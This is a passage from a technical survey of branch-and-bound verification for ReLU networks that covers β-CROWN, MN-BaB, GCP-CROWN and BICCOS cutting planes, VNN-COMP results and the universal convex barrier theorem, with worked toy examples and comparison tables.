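Setting β₂ = β₁ − 1 cancels v and leaves 0.2 + 0.5β₁, which grows without limit as β₁ increases. A lower bound can grow without limit only if the case contains no inputs, so the verifier can discard that case. Wang and colleagues point out that branch and bound with plain CROWN is incomplete because CROWN cannot detect these empty cases.

With the best slopes and multipliers, β-CROWN provably gives the same bound as a linear programme with triangle relaxations and split constraints, if both use the same pre-activation bounds l and u. It can give a tighter bound by optimising l and u as well. Using separate slopes and multipliers to bound each neuron would take too much memory, so neurons in the same layer share them.

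The method suits a graphics processor because each pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications. Standard neural network training software can compute the gradients for the slopes and multipliers. The verifier can process many cases in one batch, taking a few gradient steps on each. It can stop at any time, since soundness does not depend on reaching the optimum.

### Many loose bounds or fewer tight ones

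Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on the same three CIFAR-10 networks that De Palma and colleagues had used for their dual solvers. The table gives averages over 100 properties of the smallest network, with a one-hour limit. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing the neuron to split. BaBSR roughly estimates how much each split would raise the bound, while FSB tests BaBSR's best candidates with bound propagation.

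| Bounding method | Splitting rule | Time (s) | Cases | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, linear programmes | BaBSR | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| CROWN without split constraints | BaBSR | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
| Active Set, multivariate relaxation | BaBSR | 382 | 12,005 | 7% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN went through 42 times as many cases as Active Set and still finished in about 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the convex relaxation barrier limits β-CROWN's bound in every case, but β-CROWN bounds each case so quickly that this matters less.

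β-CROWN also certified more images than PRIMA on several standard networks. On the small convolutional MNIST network, it certified 727 of the first 1,000 images in 7 seconds each, compared with 598 in 42 seconds for PRIMA, a figure that Wang and colleagues took from an October 2021 version of the PRIMA paper. On the fully connected network that Wang and colleagues label 5 × 100 and Müller and colleagues 6 × 100, β-CROWN certified 699 images and PRIMA 510. On this network, however, β-CROWN spent 80% of its time budget on mixed-integer programmes that tightened l and u before any splitting.

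These results leave open whether joint constraints are worth using in each subproblem. The constraints make every bound slower to compute, but they may let the verifier close a branch earlier. The ETH SRI Lab, the Zurich group behind MN-BaB, argues that this can save more computation than the constraints add, because the number of subproblems grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. In a full binary tree, closing every branch seven levels earlier reduces the number of subproblems by a factor of 128.

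### Joint constraints in MN-BaB

Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, gave joint constraints multipliers too. A joint constraint on a layer with inputs x and outputs y has the form

p·y + q·x ≤ r

where p and q are lists of coefficients and r is a number. Suppose that bound propagation has reached this layer with the lower bound a·y + c on the margin. For any γ ≥ 0,

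a·y + c ≥ (a + γp)·y + γq·x + c − γr

The right-hand side is again linear, so the usual backward pass can continue with the new weights a + γp, adding the split constraints with their multipliers β at each layer. At the input, the bound has the form a₀·v + c₀. For a box of radius ε around an image v₀, the minimum is

a₀·v₀ − ε‖a₀‖₁ + c₀

where ‖a₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The weights a₀ and the constant c₀ depend on all the slopes and multipliers, which MN-BaB improves by gradient steps on a graphics processor. No linear-programming solver is involved.

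In the toy network, the joint constraint y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0 turns the margin into

0.2 + (1 − γ)(y₁ − y₂)

With γ = 0, this gives the old bound of −0.05. With γ = 1, the outputs cancel and the bound is exactly 0.2, so the verifier does not need to split. Larger values loosen the bound, and γ = 2 gives −0.55, which is sound but too loose to prove the property. Any γ between 0.2 and about 1.26 proves it.

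MN-BaB is complete for the same reason as β-CROWN. Once it has split every unstable neuron, each case is a linear problem, and the best multipliers give its exact minimum.

### Whether every case gets the joint constraints

MN-BaB uses joint constraints to bound its subproblems, contrary to Mao and colleagues' claim that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations for this. Ferrari and colleagues state that they first compute a DeepPoly bound for every subproblem and then refine it with their full method, which includes the joint constraints. Their formula for the computation a split requires also accounts for the joint constraints in each layer.

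That formula has no term for computing new convex hulls after a split, which suggests that MN-BaB reuses its existing constraints. This is sound because every execution in a smaller case is also an execution of the original problem. The reused constraints may be looser than new ones computed from the smaller case's l and u. Shmuel and Katz also generate their joint constraints only once, before splitting begins.

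### Choosing the neuron to split

BaBSR and FSB estimate the benefit of a split under single-neuron relaxations, so their scores can be misleading when joint constraints have already removed part of a neuron's error. Ferrari and colleagues therefore designed active constraint score branching (ACS), a rule that computes its scores from the multipliers.

After optimisation, a positive γ indicates that its constraint is active, meaning it holds with equality and affects the bound. For each neuron, ACS adds up the constraints' coefficients on the neuron's output, weighted by their multipliers, and takes the absolute value. It does the same for the neuron's input and adds the two numbers. Branch and bound then splits the neuron with the highest total. The multipliers are already available, so computing the scores doesn't need another backward pass.

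A second rule, cost-adjusted branching (CAB), divides any such score by the estimated number of arithmetic operations the split requires. A split with half the score of another ranks higher if it takes less than half the computation. MN-BaB recomputes l and u only for layers after the split neuron, so splits in late layers take less computation.

### Results by network and training

Ferrari and colleagues compared MN-BaB with β-CROWN and with ERAN, which here combined PRIMA with a partial mixed-integer encoding. The table gives the percentage of test images certified and the average time per image, using 1,000 images for each convolutional network and 100 for each residual network (one where some connections skip layers). Both MN-BaB columns use cost-adjusted branching.

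| Network | Training | ERAN | β-CROWN | MN-BaB, BaBSR | MN-BaB, ACS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | ordinary | 73.2 (38 s) | 71.6 (46 s) | 71.0 (21 s) | 70.3 (26 s) | 73.2 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | certified | 78.6 (6 s) | 77.7 (78 s) | 78.3 (21 s) | 77.2 (46 s) | 78.6 |
| MNIST, largest convolutional | certified | 0.5 (142 s) | out of memory | 19.2 (86 s) | 17.6 (91 s) | 37.3 |
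| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | adversarial | 47.2 (54 s) | 46.3 (18 s) | 46.1 (16 s) | 45.8 (18 s) | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | adversarial | 48.2 (128 s) | 50.3 (55 s) | 49.4 (50 s) | 51.5 (37 s) | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet6-A | adversarial, weaker | 45 (115 s) | 52 (263 s) | 48 (203 s) | 55 (171 s) | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet6-B | adversarial, stronger | 66 (49 s) | 67 (106 s) | 65 (51 s) | 67 (38 s) | 71 |
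| CIFAR-10, ResNet8-A | adversarial, weaker | 11 (363 s) | 18 (497 s) | 19 (391 s) | 23 (371 s) | 70 |

ERAN certified the most images on three of the four smaller convolutional networks and reached the upper limit on two of them, so a new verifier could gain little there. MN-BaB did best on the larger networks that ERAN could not handle well. ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B have the same architecture, so the difference between them comes from training. After the stronger adversarial training, β-CROWN and MN-BaB both certified 67 images, close to the limit of 71. After the weaker training, MN-BaB certified 55 and β-CROWN 52, both far from the limit of 75.

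The 28% gain in certified accuracy that Ferrari and colleagues report is a relative figure for ResNet8-A, where MN-BaB certified 23 of 100 images and β-CROWN certified 18.

MN-BaB's lead on the large convolutional CIFAR-10 network is also doubtful. Ferrari and colleagues took β-CROWN's 50.3% from a workshop version of the β-CROWN paper, but the full paper reports 51.6%, slightly more than MN-BaB's 51.5%. On the large MNIST network, the full paper reports 79.3% for β-CROWN, above the table's upper limit of 78.6%. Either the two studies tested slightly different problems or one of the figures is wrong, so a difference of about one point is weak evidence that one verifier is better.

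OVAL, a branch-and-bound tool that uses the multivariate relaxation of one neuron, certified 50.6% on the large CIFAR-10 network. It does not support residual networks, where joint constraints looked most useful, so these two ways past the barrier have not been compared there.

### What joint constraints and branching each add

Ferrari and colleagues also tested MN-BaB with different parts switched on and off, on the two networks with the same architecture. Each entry gives the number of images certified out of 100 and the average time, with a limit of 600 seconds per image.

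| Splitting rule | Joint constraints | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | no | 30 (0.4 s) | 58 (0.7 s) |
| No splitting | yes | 39 (13 s) | 61 (4 s) |
| BaBSR | no | 42 (247 s) | 61 (78 s) |
| BaBSR | yes | 47 (213 s) | 63 (66 s) |
| FSB | yes | 45 (240 s) | 64 (67 s) |
| ACS | yes | 51 (186 s) | 65 (52 s) |
| BaBSR with CAB | no | 46 (219 s) | 63 (65 s) |
| BaBSR with CAB | yes | 48 (203 s) | 65 (51 s) |
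| ACS with CAB | yes | 55 (171 s) | 67 (38 s) |

On ResNet6-A, joint constraints certify 9 more images without splitting, 5 more with BaBSR, and 2 more with BaBSR and CAB. Joint constraints and splitting partly replace each other, since splitting can also certify many of the images that joint constraints can. With joint constraints in place, splitting certifies 6 to 16 more images, depending on the splitting rule.

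The largest gain comes from using the joint constraints to choose the splits. With joint constraints and CAB, replacing BaBSR with ACS raises the number of images certified on ResNet6-A from 48 to 55. ACS needs the multipliers of the joint constraints, so this gain depends on using both. With BaBSR and CAB, MN-BaB certified fewer images than β-CROWN, 48 against 52, despite its tighter relaxation.

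The effect on the size of the tree is much larger. To prove the same lower bound, MN-BaB needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer cases with joint constraints than without them. ACS reduced the number by another factor of 10 to 100, although on ResNet6-A it helped for only about three quarters of the properties. But a 100-fold reduction corresponds to fewer than seven levels of a full binary tree, and a difficult property may need many more splits. Joint constraints also make each case take longer to bound. The average times understate the benefit because properties that time out with every method dominate the averages. On the harder properties, the version with BaBSR and no joint constraints took up to 33 times as long as full MN-BaB.

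### Needing fewer binary variables

The usual mixed-integer encoding has one binary variable for every unstable neuron, so in the worst case its search grows as fast as the tree of cases. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) showed that an exact encoding can omit some of these variables in the last hidden layer.

They write a ReLU as (x + |x|)/2 and look at the sign of the coefficient on each |x| in the margin. The outputs of the last hidden layer affect only the margin. If an output y has a positive weight, minimising the margin pushes y down until it equals the larger of 0 and x, so the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x are enough. If the weight is negative, minimisation pushes y up, and the programme needs the binary variable z to keep y at its true value. In the toy network, only the second neuron has a negative weight, so only it needs a binary variable. This is also why splitting on it alone was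 enough.

Maximisation reverses the roles of the two signs. For n unstable neurons, the usual encoding needs 2n variables across the lower-bound and upper-bound problems, while SART needs n, which is the 50% reduction that Xu and colleagues report. With 30 negative and 70 positive weights, for example, the lower bound needs 30 variables and the upper bound 70. The worst-case number of sign patterns falls from 2¹⁰⁰ for each problem to 2³⁰ for the lower bound and 2⁷⁰ for the upper. The total number of patterns is smallest when the signs are evenly balanced, but Xu and colleagues have not tested whether balanced networks are easier to verify.

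The same saving is not available in earlier layers, because their outputs feed into the equations for later neurons. Xu and colleagues state that no complete encoding can use fewer variables than SART unless P = NP. Assuming P ≠ NP does not seem enough to rule out, say, halving the variables in every layer, since the search would still be exponential. The claim is more convincing if it is limited to encodings of SART's own form.

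Their verifier, LayerABS, extends the benefit by treating each intermediate layer in turn as if it were the last. This gives tighter bounds l and u, which make more of the later neurons stable. It first tries DeepPoly, then encodes only the last two layers exactly, and encodes the whole network only if the property is still undecided. The table shows how many of 100 MNIST properties each method proved or refuted within 2,000 seconds.

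| Network | Usual encoding | SART | LayerABS, usual encoding | LayerABS, SART | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 50 | 81 | 83 | 85 | 87 | 47 |
| 5 × 80 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 83 | 49 |
| 6 × 100 | 62 | 64 | 83 | 83 | 51 |
| 9 × 100 | 52 | 55 | 83 | 84 | 45 |
| 10 × 80 | 73 | 74 | 88 | 90 | 58 |
| 9 × 200 | 21 | 22 | 74 | 75 | 59 |

SART decides at most three more properties than the usual encoding on these networks, and at most two more within LayerABS. With the full encoding, it also reduces the average time on properties that did not time out by 10% to 30%. Most of LayerABS's advantage comes from working in stages, which raises the number of properties decided on the 9 × 200 network from 21 to 74 even with the usual encoding.

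All six networks are fully connected and have at most 1,800 hidden neurons, few enough that exact encodings are still practical. Xu and colleagues did not test MN-BaB. They note that it reduces the number of cases during the search, whereas SART reduces the number of binary variables before the search, so a verifier could use both.

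## Cutting planes that link neurons in different layers

Each joint constraint in MN-BaB covers the inputs and outputs of a few neurons in one layer. Mixed-integer solvers use cutting planes, or cuts, which can combine variables from any part of the network. Cuts are extra inequalities that every true execution of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. Before branching, the solver adds them to tighten its linear programme. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) noticed that a mixed-integer solver could quickly prove some properties on which the best branch-and-bound verifiers ran out of time, sometimes without any splitting. They attributed this to the solver's cuts and built a verifier that uses them on a graphics processor.

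### Inequalities over any neurons

Let x, y and z be the lists of all pre-activations, outputs and on-off variables in the network, where z is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. A cut has the form

h·x + g·y + q·z ≤ d

where h, g and q are lists of coefficients and d is a number. PRIMA's joint constraints are a special case in which q is zero and the other nonzero coefficients all belong to one layer. Even a split constraint such as x ≤ 0 has this form.

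The maximum of three numbers between 0 and 1 shows what a cut can add. The network computes y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₂ + y₁ − x₃), where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are now the network's inputs, and its output is x₃ + y₂. Relaxing each neuron over the box of its inputs gave an upper bound of 3/2. Now add the cut

y₂ ≤ 1 − x₃

If the second neuron is off, this holds because y₂ = 0 and x₃ ≤ 1. If it is on, y₂ = x₂ + y₁ − x₃, where x₂ + y₁ = max(x₁, x₂) ≤ 1. The proof depends on both neurons, the first of which feeds the second. With the cut, the upper bound on the output is exactly 1.

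The on-off variables also allow rounding. Suppose a verifier has derived z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 and z₁ ≤ z₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 2z₁ ≤ 1, so z₁ is at most 1/2. Since z₁ must be 0 or 1 in a true execution, it must be 0. The new cut z₁ ≤ 0 removes the relaxed point z₁ = z₂ = 1/2, which satisfies both original inequalities. Gomory cuts and mixed-integer rounding cuts, two standard families in commercial solvers, use this kind of rounding.

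### Solver cuts in GCP-CROWN

GCP-CROWN, the verifier of Zhang and colleagues, gives each cut a non-negative multiplier, as MN-BaB does for joint constraints. The terms in x and y only change the weights in the backward pass. The terms in z need an extra step because ordinary bound propagation has already eliminated z.

Suppose the backward pass reaches an unstable neuron with the terms −ay + cz, where a is positive and c comes from the cuts. The mixed-integer encoding has the limits y ≤ uz and y ≤ x − l(1 − z). Weighting these limits so that z cancels gives

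−ay + cz ≥ −π(x − l), with π = (au − c)/(u − l)

as long as π is between 0 and a. (Otherwise, GCP-CROWN moves π to the nearer end of that range and adjusts the constant.) Without cuts, c is 0 and this is the usual upper line with slope u/(u − l). A cut on z tilts that line, and gradient steps on the multipliers find a good tilt.

The solver CPLEX generates the cuts on the CPU, with its own branching switched off. Meanwhile, the GPU runs branch and bound and collects any new cuts in each round. CPLEX derives every cut for the whole problem, so each one holds in every subproblem. If CPLEX finds no cuts, GCP-CROWN behaves like β-CROWN. The verifier also handles the easiest subproblems first, so that stronger cuts are available by the time it reaches the hard ones.

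Zhang and colleagues tested GCP-CROWN on the three CIFAR-10 networks from the earlier comparison of β-CROWN with Active Set. The table gives averages over 100 properties per network, with a one-hour limit. "Solver alone" refers to a mixed-integer solver with pre-activation bounds from α-CROWN.

| Network | Method | Time (s) | Cases | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | β-CROWN | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |
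| Smallest | Solver alone | 336 | 8,523 | 3% |
| Smallest | GCP-CROWN | 4.1 | 2,581 | 0% |
| Wide | β-CROWN | 78 | 116,913 | 2% |
| Wide | Solver alone | 204 | 2,030 | 0% |
| Wide | GCP-CROWN | 3.0 | 2,095 | 0% |
| Deep | β-CROWN | 5.7 | 41 | 0% |
| Deep | Solver alone | 77 | 1,364 | 0% |
| Deep | GCP-CROWN | 3.9 | 111 | 0% |

The averages exaggerate the speed-up on typical properties. On the smallest network, three timeouts of 3,600 seconds account for 108 seconds of β-CROWN's 118-second average, and the other 97 properties took about 10.5 seconds each. The cuts helped most on the few properties that β-CROWN could not finish. On the deep network, β-CROWN needed only 41 cases on average, so cuts could save little.

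The 2021 competition included 30 harder properties of similar networks. At most 27 of these properties could be true, and GCP-CROWN proved 23, compared with 15 for the solver alone, 11 for the competition version of α,β-CROWN and 10 for MN-BaB. The gain over α,β-CROWN was smaller on 72 properties of residual CIFAR-10 networks, where GCP-CROWN proved 63 and α,β-CROWN proved 58.

### Cuts from cases already proved

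Solver-generated cuts are not available for large networks. On networks for the image datasets CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, CPLEX could not solve even its first linear programme within 200 seconds, so it never generated any cuts. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) presents BICCOS, a method that obtains cuts from the branch-and-bound tree instead.

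Suppose the verifier has proved the case "neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off". Any remaining counterexample must break at least one of these two conditions, so z₁ and 1 − z₂ cannot both be 1:

z₁ + (1 − z₂) ≤ 1

A literal is a condition of the form "neuron i is on" or "neuron i is off". For a proved case with k literals, BICCOS sums z over the neurons that are on and 1 − z over those that are off, and requires the total to be at most k − 1.

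Unlike an ordinary cut, this inequality can remove true executions. In the toy network, it removes the valid input v = −0.25, which turns the first neuron on and the second off and has a margin of 0.45. This is safe because the verifier has already proved that every execution in this case has a positive margin. However, any bound computed with the cut applies only to the remaining executions.

The cut has no effect on the rest of the tree that produced it. Every other open case reverses at least one of the k literals, which makes one term of the sum 0. The other terms are at most 1 each, so the sum is already at most k − 1.

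### Dropping literals

BICCOS makes its cuts useful by shortening them. In the toy network, the margin is at least 0.2 whenever the second neuron is off, whatever the first neuron does. The literal "neuron 1 on" is therefore unnecessary, and without it the cut becomes

1 − z₂ ≤ 0

This forces the second neuron on. The relaxation then allows only inputs with v ≥ 0, where the lower bound on the margin is 0.7, which completes the proof. The longer cut leaves the bound at −0.05, because the relaxation still allows z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0.25 at v = −0.5.

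The shorter cut also reduces the tree that starts by splitting neuron 1, from the seven cases in the previous section to five. Once the verifier has proved the case "neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off" and shortened the cut, the case "neuron 1 off" contains no inputs, since it would need both v ≤ −0.5 and v ≥ 0. The verifier can therefore close it without another split.

The verifier can't justify dropping the other literal, because with only "neuron 1 on" the lower bound is −0.05, which doesn't prove the property for that case. In another network, adding the cut z₁ ≤ 0 without such a proof could remove a real counterexample and lead the verifier to certify a false property. BICCOS therefore recomputes the bound after dropping literals and keeps the shorter cut only if the bound is still non-negative. It can use earlier cuts in this check because none of them removes a counterexample.

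With m unstable neurons, a cut with k literals rules out 2^(m−k) sign patterns, so dropping a literal doubles that number. BICCOS scores each literal by how much its split raised the lower bound. It keeps every literal with a positive multiplier and drops a fixed share of the others, lowest scores first. It repeats this until the proof fails, then merges pairs of cuts where it can, as in the rounding example.

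Zhou and colleagues also changed the search so that BICCOS explores cases near the root first, because these have few literals and so give stronger cuts. Before the main search, BICCOS briefly grows several trees that start with different splits. A cut that has no effect in its own tree may still tighten bounds in another. BICCOS then keeps the tree it has expanded most often, along with the cuts from all the trees.

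Zhou and colleagues had to extend GCP-CROWN to use these cuts in bound propagation, because its formulas did not handle on-off variables already fixed by a split. Their version adds multipliers for the fixed variables, so all cases can share one list of cuts.

### Results by network size

The table gives the percentage of properties that each method proved. The first five rows use 200 images per network, and the last two use 200 properties each. The 2022 competition set has 30 properties. "Automatic" is the default version of BICCOS, which adds solver cuts and the search over several trees when they are expected to help.

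| Benchmark | β-CROWN | Solver cuts | BICCOS cuts | Automatic | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2022 competition set | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 90 or 97 |
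| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

(Zhou and colleagues give two different limits for the 2022 competition set.)

Solver cuts did better than BICCOS cuts on that set and slightly better on two of the CIFAR-10 networks. On the two large benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, solver cuts brought no gain, while BICCOS proved six and five more properties than β-CROWN, respectively. The size of these large networks is unclear. Zhou and colleagues give a range of 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters in one place and 5.4 to over 30 million in another, while Ladner and colleagues list 2.5 to 3.8 million for the 2026 competition.

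The search over several trees adds little by itself. In Zhou and colleagues' breakdown, it raises the result on CNN-B-Adv from 52.0% to 52.5%. They credit it with raising the result to 54.5%, but that figure comes from the automatic version, which can also use solver cuts. Across all ten benchmarks in the breakdown, the extra trees helped on two, by one image each, and hurt on four.

Part of GCP-CROWN's earlier gain may have come from comparison with an older baseline. On the property set from the 2021 competition, it proved about twice as many properties as the version of α,β-CROWN that had competed. On the 2022 set, where Zhou and colleagues ran both methods themselves, solver cuts raised the number of properties proved from 20 to 25. The two sets contain different properties, so the gains are not directly comparable.

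BICCOS takes about 3 to 20 seconds per hard property to shorten cuts. This is worthwhile only if the time limit allows enough branch and bound for the cuts to help.

### Clipping the input region

A linear constraint can also shrink the region the verifier still has to search. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) does this with constraints that bound propagation already produces. One of its two algorithms removes parts of the input region that the verifier has already proved safe or that lie outside the current case. The other uses the constraints to tighten the pre-activation bounds l and u throughout the network. Both run on a GPU without an external solver.

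Clipping can prove the toy property without any splitting. With the lower line y ≥ x for the first neuron, bound propagation gives

F(v) ≥ 0.2 + 0.5v

The minimum over the whole region is −0.3, which is negative and so proves nothing by itself. But the right-hand side is positive for every v above −0.4, so any counterexample must lie between −1 and −0.4. On this interval, the second neuron is always off, and the margin is at least 0.2. The line with slope 0.5 gives a higher minimum, −0.05, but its bound is the same negative number at every v, so it rules out no inputs.

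In an image with thousands of pixels, one inequality rarely narrows any pixel's range by much, because the other pixels can compensate. Using the constraints to tighten l and u directly avoids this problem. According to *Clip-and-Verify*, the combined method tightened bounds on several benchmarks and could greatly reduce the number of cases. The method was part of the version of α,β-CROWN that won the 2025 competition. That competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

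### Conflict clauses and quadratic cuts

NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, also learns from failed sign patterns, but it uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, it records a rule against that combination. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a rule can only prevent the search from repeating the combination, whereas a cut can tighten bounds before the verifier has split any of the neurons involved. They suggest translating learned rules into cuts as future work.

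The semidefinite verifier of Boyer and colleagues uses quadratic cuts, which come from multiplying two valid linear inequalities. For example, multiplying u − x ≥ 0 by x − l ≥ 0 gives (u − x)(x − l) ≥ 0. Semidefinite relaxations have variables for such products, including products of neurons in consecutive layers, so they can use these inequalities directly. Earlier versions had to solve a separate problem for every rival class, which left time for only a few cuts. Boyer and colleagues add one variable per rival class to select the most dangerous class, so a single problem covers all of them. They also add new cuts that link these variables to the class scores.

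### Cuts in the 2026 competition

Of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026, only α,β-CROWN lists cutting planes in its description, which names GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. No description mentions a multi-neuron relaxation. Ladner and colleagues do not say which benchmarks α,β-CROWN used cuts on, so the results can't show directly how much the cuts contributed.

The table shows how many properties six of the tools proved on four benchmarks. The last benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but have more unstable neurons.

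| Tool and place | Main methods | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Certified training | ReluSplitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, 1st | Optimised slopes, cuts, branch and bound | 127 | 139 | 27 | 96 |
| Vibecheck, 2nd | Optimised slopes, mixed-integer solver, branch and bound | 125 | 139 | 22 | 96 |
| PyRAT, 3rd | Zonotopes (symmetric polytopes), branch and bound | 88 | 75 | 6 | 70 |
| NeuralSAT, 4th | Clause learning, linear programmes | 104 | 100 | 16 | 84 |
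| Bright, 7th | β-CROWN bounds, branch and bound | 89 | 104 | not entered | 58 |
| SuperSimple, 9th | Optimised slopes, no splitting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

Vibecheck lists no cuts of its own, although its mixed-integer solver may generate some internally. It still proved 1,947 properties across the main track, only 35 fewer than α,β-CROWN. On the four benchmarks, it fell furthest behind on the networks with certified training, where it proved 22 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 27.

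SuperSimple's results roughly indicate how many properties bounds can prove without splitting. It proved 544 in the main track, more than a quarter of α,β-CROWN's total, including 120 of the 121 that α,β-CROWN proved on a malware benchmark. It proved none on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but those results are less informative because the benchmark designers had removed properties that plain CROWN could prove, and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

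Proofs in the contest are also harder to check than counterexamples. ACT, which placed tenth, reported proofs for all 200 properties of a vision-transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most properties with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

### Tighter bounds or more splitting

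A tighter bound saves time only if it reduces the number of cases by a larger factor than it increases the time per case. Cuts did this easily on the smallest CIFAR-10 network in the GCP-CROWN experiments. Dividing the average time by the average number of cases gives about 0.6 milliseconds per case for β-CROWN, 1.6 for GCP-CROWN and 39 for the solver alone. GCP-CROWN took almost three times as long per case as β-CROWN but needed 80 times fewer cases. Its time per case stayed low because all cases share the same cuts and the solver runs on a CPU that would otherwise be mostly idle.

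On TinyImageNet, where the solver produced no useful cuts, adding it raised the average time from 29 to 32 seconds and reduced the number of proofs by one. BICCOS cuts lowered the average time to 14 seconds and increased the number of proofs by five. Tighter bounds are therefore worth computing when the verifier can find them quickly and reuse them, which depends on the size of the network.

The quality of the implementation may matter more than either choice. Bright, which uses the same kind of bounds as β-CROWN, proved 89 properties on CIFAR-100 in 2026, while β-CROWN without cuts had proved 119 in tests by Zhou and colleagues. The hardware differed, and the properties may have too, but the difference of 30 is five times the number of properties that BICCOS cuts added on that benchmark.

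Tighter relaxations have a greater advantage when input regions are larger. According to Chiu and colleagues, cuts, clipping and branch and bound usually become less effective as the radius grows, because the number of unstable neurons rises rapidly and the linear relaxations get looser. On five networks with Euclidean balls as input regions, their tighter bounds certified 17 to 57.5 percentage points more images than the best earlier methods. Adding branch and bound increased this lead to between 27 and 63.5 points.

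## Why no fixed convex relaxation is exact for every network

On the toy network, one joint constraint closes the whole gap without any splitting. In a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, Mao and colleagues proved that no relaxation covering only a fixed number of adjacent layers at a time, or even a fixed fraction of them, can do this for every network, regardless of computing time. They call this limit the universal convex barrier.

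### The ideal relaxations P₁ and Pᵣ

To deal with all layerwise relaxations at once, Mao and colleagues study the tightest one, which they call P₁. It counts affine layers and ReLU layers separately and handles them in order:

1. Start with a convex set S of values that the layer's inputs may take. For the first layer, S is the input region.
2. Pair every input in S with the layer's true output for it.
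3. Take the convex hull of these pairs.
4. Use the outputs that occur in the hull as the set S for the next layer.

No sound layerwise relaxation can be tighter than P₁, because the constraints of any such relaxation must hold for all the pairs in step 2. P₁ therefore gives bounds at least as good as those of the triangle relaxation, k-ReLU and PRIMA. It takes too much computation for large networks, but if P₁ is not exact for a network, no other sound layerwise relaxation is either.

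The relaxation Pᵣ takes the convex hull of all the values that can occur together in each run of r adjacent layers. For a network with L layers, P_L is the convex hull of all true executions, so its bounds are exact.

P₁ is exact for every network with one hidden layer. An affine layer maps a convex set to a convex set, so the set S for the ReLU layer contains only pre-activations that some input produces. The hull over the ReLU layer is therefore exact, and the output is a linear function of that layer's outputs. A counterexample to P₁ thus needs at least two ReLU layers.

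### A counterexample with one input

Let x lie between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) = x + 1

u₂ = ReLU(x)

and the rest of the network computes

|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1/2|

using two ReLUs for each absolute value, as in |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). In terms of x, the output is |x| + |ReLU(x) − 1/2|. It falls from 3/2 to 1/2 as x goes from −1 to 0, stays at 1/2 until x = 1/2, and then rises to 3/2 again. The true minimum is 1/2.

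| Point | u₁ | u₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | 0 | 0 | 3/2 |
| x = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x = 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x = 1 | 2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Average of x = −1 and x = 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The true values of (u₁, u₂) form a bent line from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 1), and their convex hull is the triangle with these three corners. The hull contains (1, 1/2), halfway between the two ends of the line. No input produces this point, but P₁ must allow it as an input to the next layer, where all four ReLUs have a pre-activation of 0. They therefore output 0, and so does the network. P₁ gives a lower bound of 0.

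The first hidden layer has only one unstable neuron, so grouping it with others cannot tighten its relaxation. The ordinary triangle relaxation also gives a lower bound of 0, since the output is a sum of ReLUs and every triangle requires y ≥ 0. For this network, the most powerful layerwise relaxation is therefore no better than the simplest, and neither can prove that the output exceeds 1/4, even though it does.

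### From one network to a theorem

Two lemmas extend the example to other networks and input regions. Lemma 3.1 states that, under P₁, the constraints on later layers never remove values from an earlier layer's set. P₁ derives those constraints from that set, so for each value in the set, the values that the network computes in later layers satisfy them.

Lemma 3.2 splits a network into a first part f₁ and a second part f₂. On an input region X, the P₁ bounds satisfy

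lower bound ≤ min of f₂ over conv(f₁(X))

upper bound ≥ max of f₂ over conv(f₁(X))

where conv(f₁(X)) is the convex hull of the values that the first part can output. The set that P₁ allows at the split is convex and contains f₁(X), so it contains this hull. By Lemma 3.1, every point of the hull remains available with its true continuation. P₁ therefore fails whenever f₂ takes a lower value somewhere in the hull than anywhere on the true outputs of f₁. In the example, f₂ is the sum of absolute values, and (1, 1/2) is such a point.

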